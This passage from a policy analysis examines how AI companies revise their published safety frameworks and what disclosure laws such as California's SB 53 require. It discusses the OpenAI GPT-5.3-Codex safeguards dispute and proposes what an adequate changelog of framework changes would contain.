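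A court could find that the separation doesn't work, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description too, whatever Anthropic calls it. But the law requires each company to have "a" framework, which suggests that one is enough, so Anthropic's reading seems more natural.

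The public record of past versions is also less complete for the legal document, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. If a company redacts anything, SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require companies to keep old versions online.

### Complaints and enforcement

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have acted against an AI company for failing to disclose a change to its safety framework. Most public complaints have been about companies breaking their frameworks, and the deleted pledges that attracted the most attention were in documents the new laws don't cover.

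xAI removed its numerical limit on lying, one of its unexplained revisions, in June 2026, nearly six months after SB 53 took effect. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revised document is its framework under SB 53, it had 30 days to publish a justification. The company could argue that the change was immaterial, or it may have explained its reasons somewhere Zhu didn't find. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so the AI Office may have a changelog that the public has not seen.

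A company can narrow a commitment without editing its text, as a dispute over OpenAI shows. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

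A company that reinterprets its framework has no duty to publish a justification, because the text hasn't changed. If it later edits the text to match, it can call the edit a clarification. Regulators would then have to decide what the old text meant before they could say whether the change was material. Stelling and colleagues observe that even what counts as a violation of a company's own framework is legally unclear.

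Gallagher also doubts that the penalties would deter anyone. At the time of writing, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine. That deterrent depends on the attorney general's willingness to sue, since private citizens can't sue over a missing justification.

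The state duties may not last, because federal law can override SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### What adequate notice would contain

No single rule or company provides everything a reader needs. An adequate notice would have four parts:

1. **A complete changelog.** It lists every material change with the old rule, the new one and whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser.
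2. **A redline.** Readers can use it to check that the changelog is complete.
3. **Reasons.** The company gives one for each weakening, since a general remark about the whole revision may explain none of them.
4. **Archived versions.** Every earlier text stays online at a permanent address, with the dates on which it applied.

An entry can be short. For its promise to test fine-tuned models, OpenAI could have written: "We previously said we would test versions fine-tuned for misuse. We now expect to do this mainly for models whose weights we release, because attackers usually can't fine-tune our other models. This narrows our commitment." That would have addressed most of Adler's complaint about secrecy, though not the complaint about the policy itself.

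Anthropic comes closest to this standard with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company often provides redlines and usually gives reasons, but it published no redline for version 3.0, when readers most needed one. OpenAI linked its latest usage policy to the previous version, but its changelogs are often vague or incomplete. Meta and Google DeepMind have described their revisions but left out some of the changes, and xAI has provided none of the four parts.

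Precise commitments also make it easier to check whether a company has announced a change. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders have a reference point for spotting any weakening. A company that changes a limit from 1% to 5% cannot plausibly call this a clarification in its changelog. If it changes "acceptable" risk to "appropriate" risk, readers can't tell whether the commitment has weakened.

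At present, each company decides for itself which changes are material. Gallagher proposes that safety standards in general follow the model of financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. This model would suit changelogs particularly well, because the board could define a material change once and the auditors that Illinois requires could apply the definition.

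### Would strict rules discourage pledges?

A company that expects to have to explain every weakened commitment may promise less in the first place. It can write "may" instead of "will", move its ambitious goals to a document the law doesn't cover, or publish only what the law requires. Anthropic's thin compliance framework fits this prediction. So does Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework at least once a year instead of every six months, which it attributed to "regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires only an annual review, so the legal minimum may have replaced a stricter voluntary practice.

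But the duty to comply explains these examples better than the duty to give notice. A company can be penalised under SB 53 for breaking its framework, which is a strong reason to keep the framework modest. Giving notice of a change is much less of a burden, because the company can still drop the promise if it says so and explains why. And the public can't rely much anyway on a pledge that a company would make only if it could later withdraw it in secret.

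The objection is stronger for principles pages and commitment lists, which companies don't have to publish at all. If every edit to such a page required a formal justification, lawyers might well advise taking the page down. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring less of companies, such as keeping old versions online and posting a redline whenever the text changes. Companies would not have to defend the change or admit to breaking a promise. Readers would still have to judge whether the new text was weaker, but they would no longer need luck or an outside archive to find out that it had changed.
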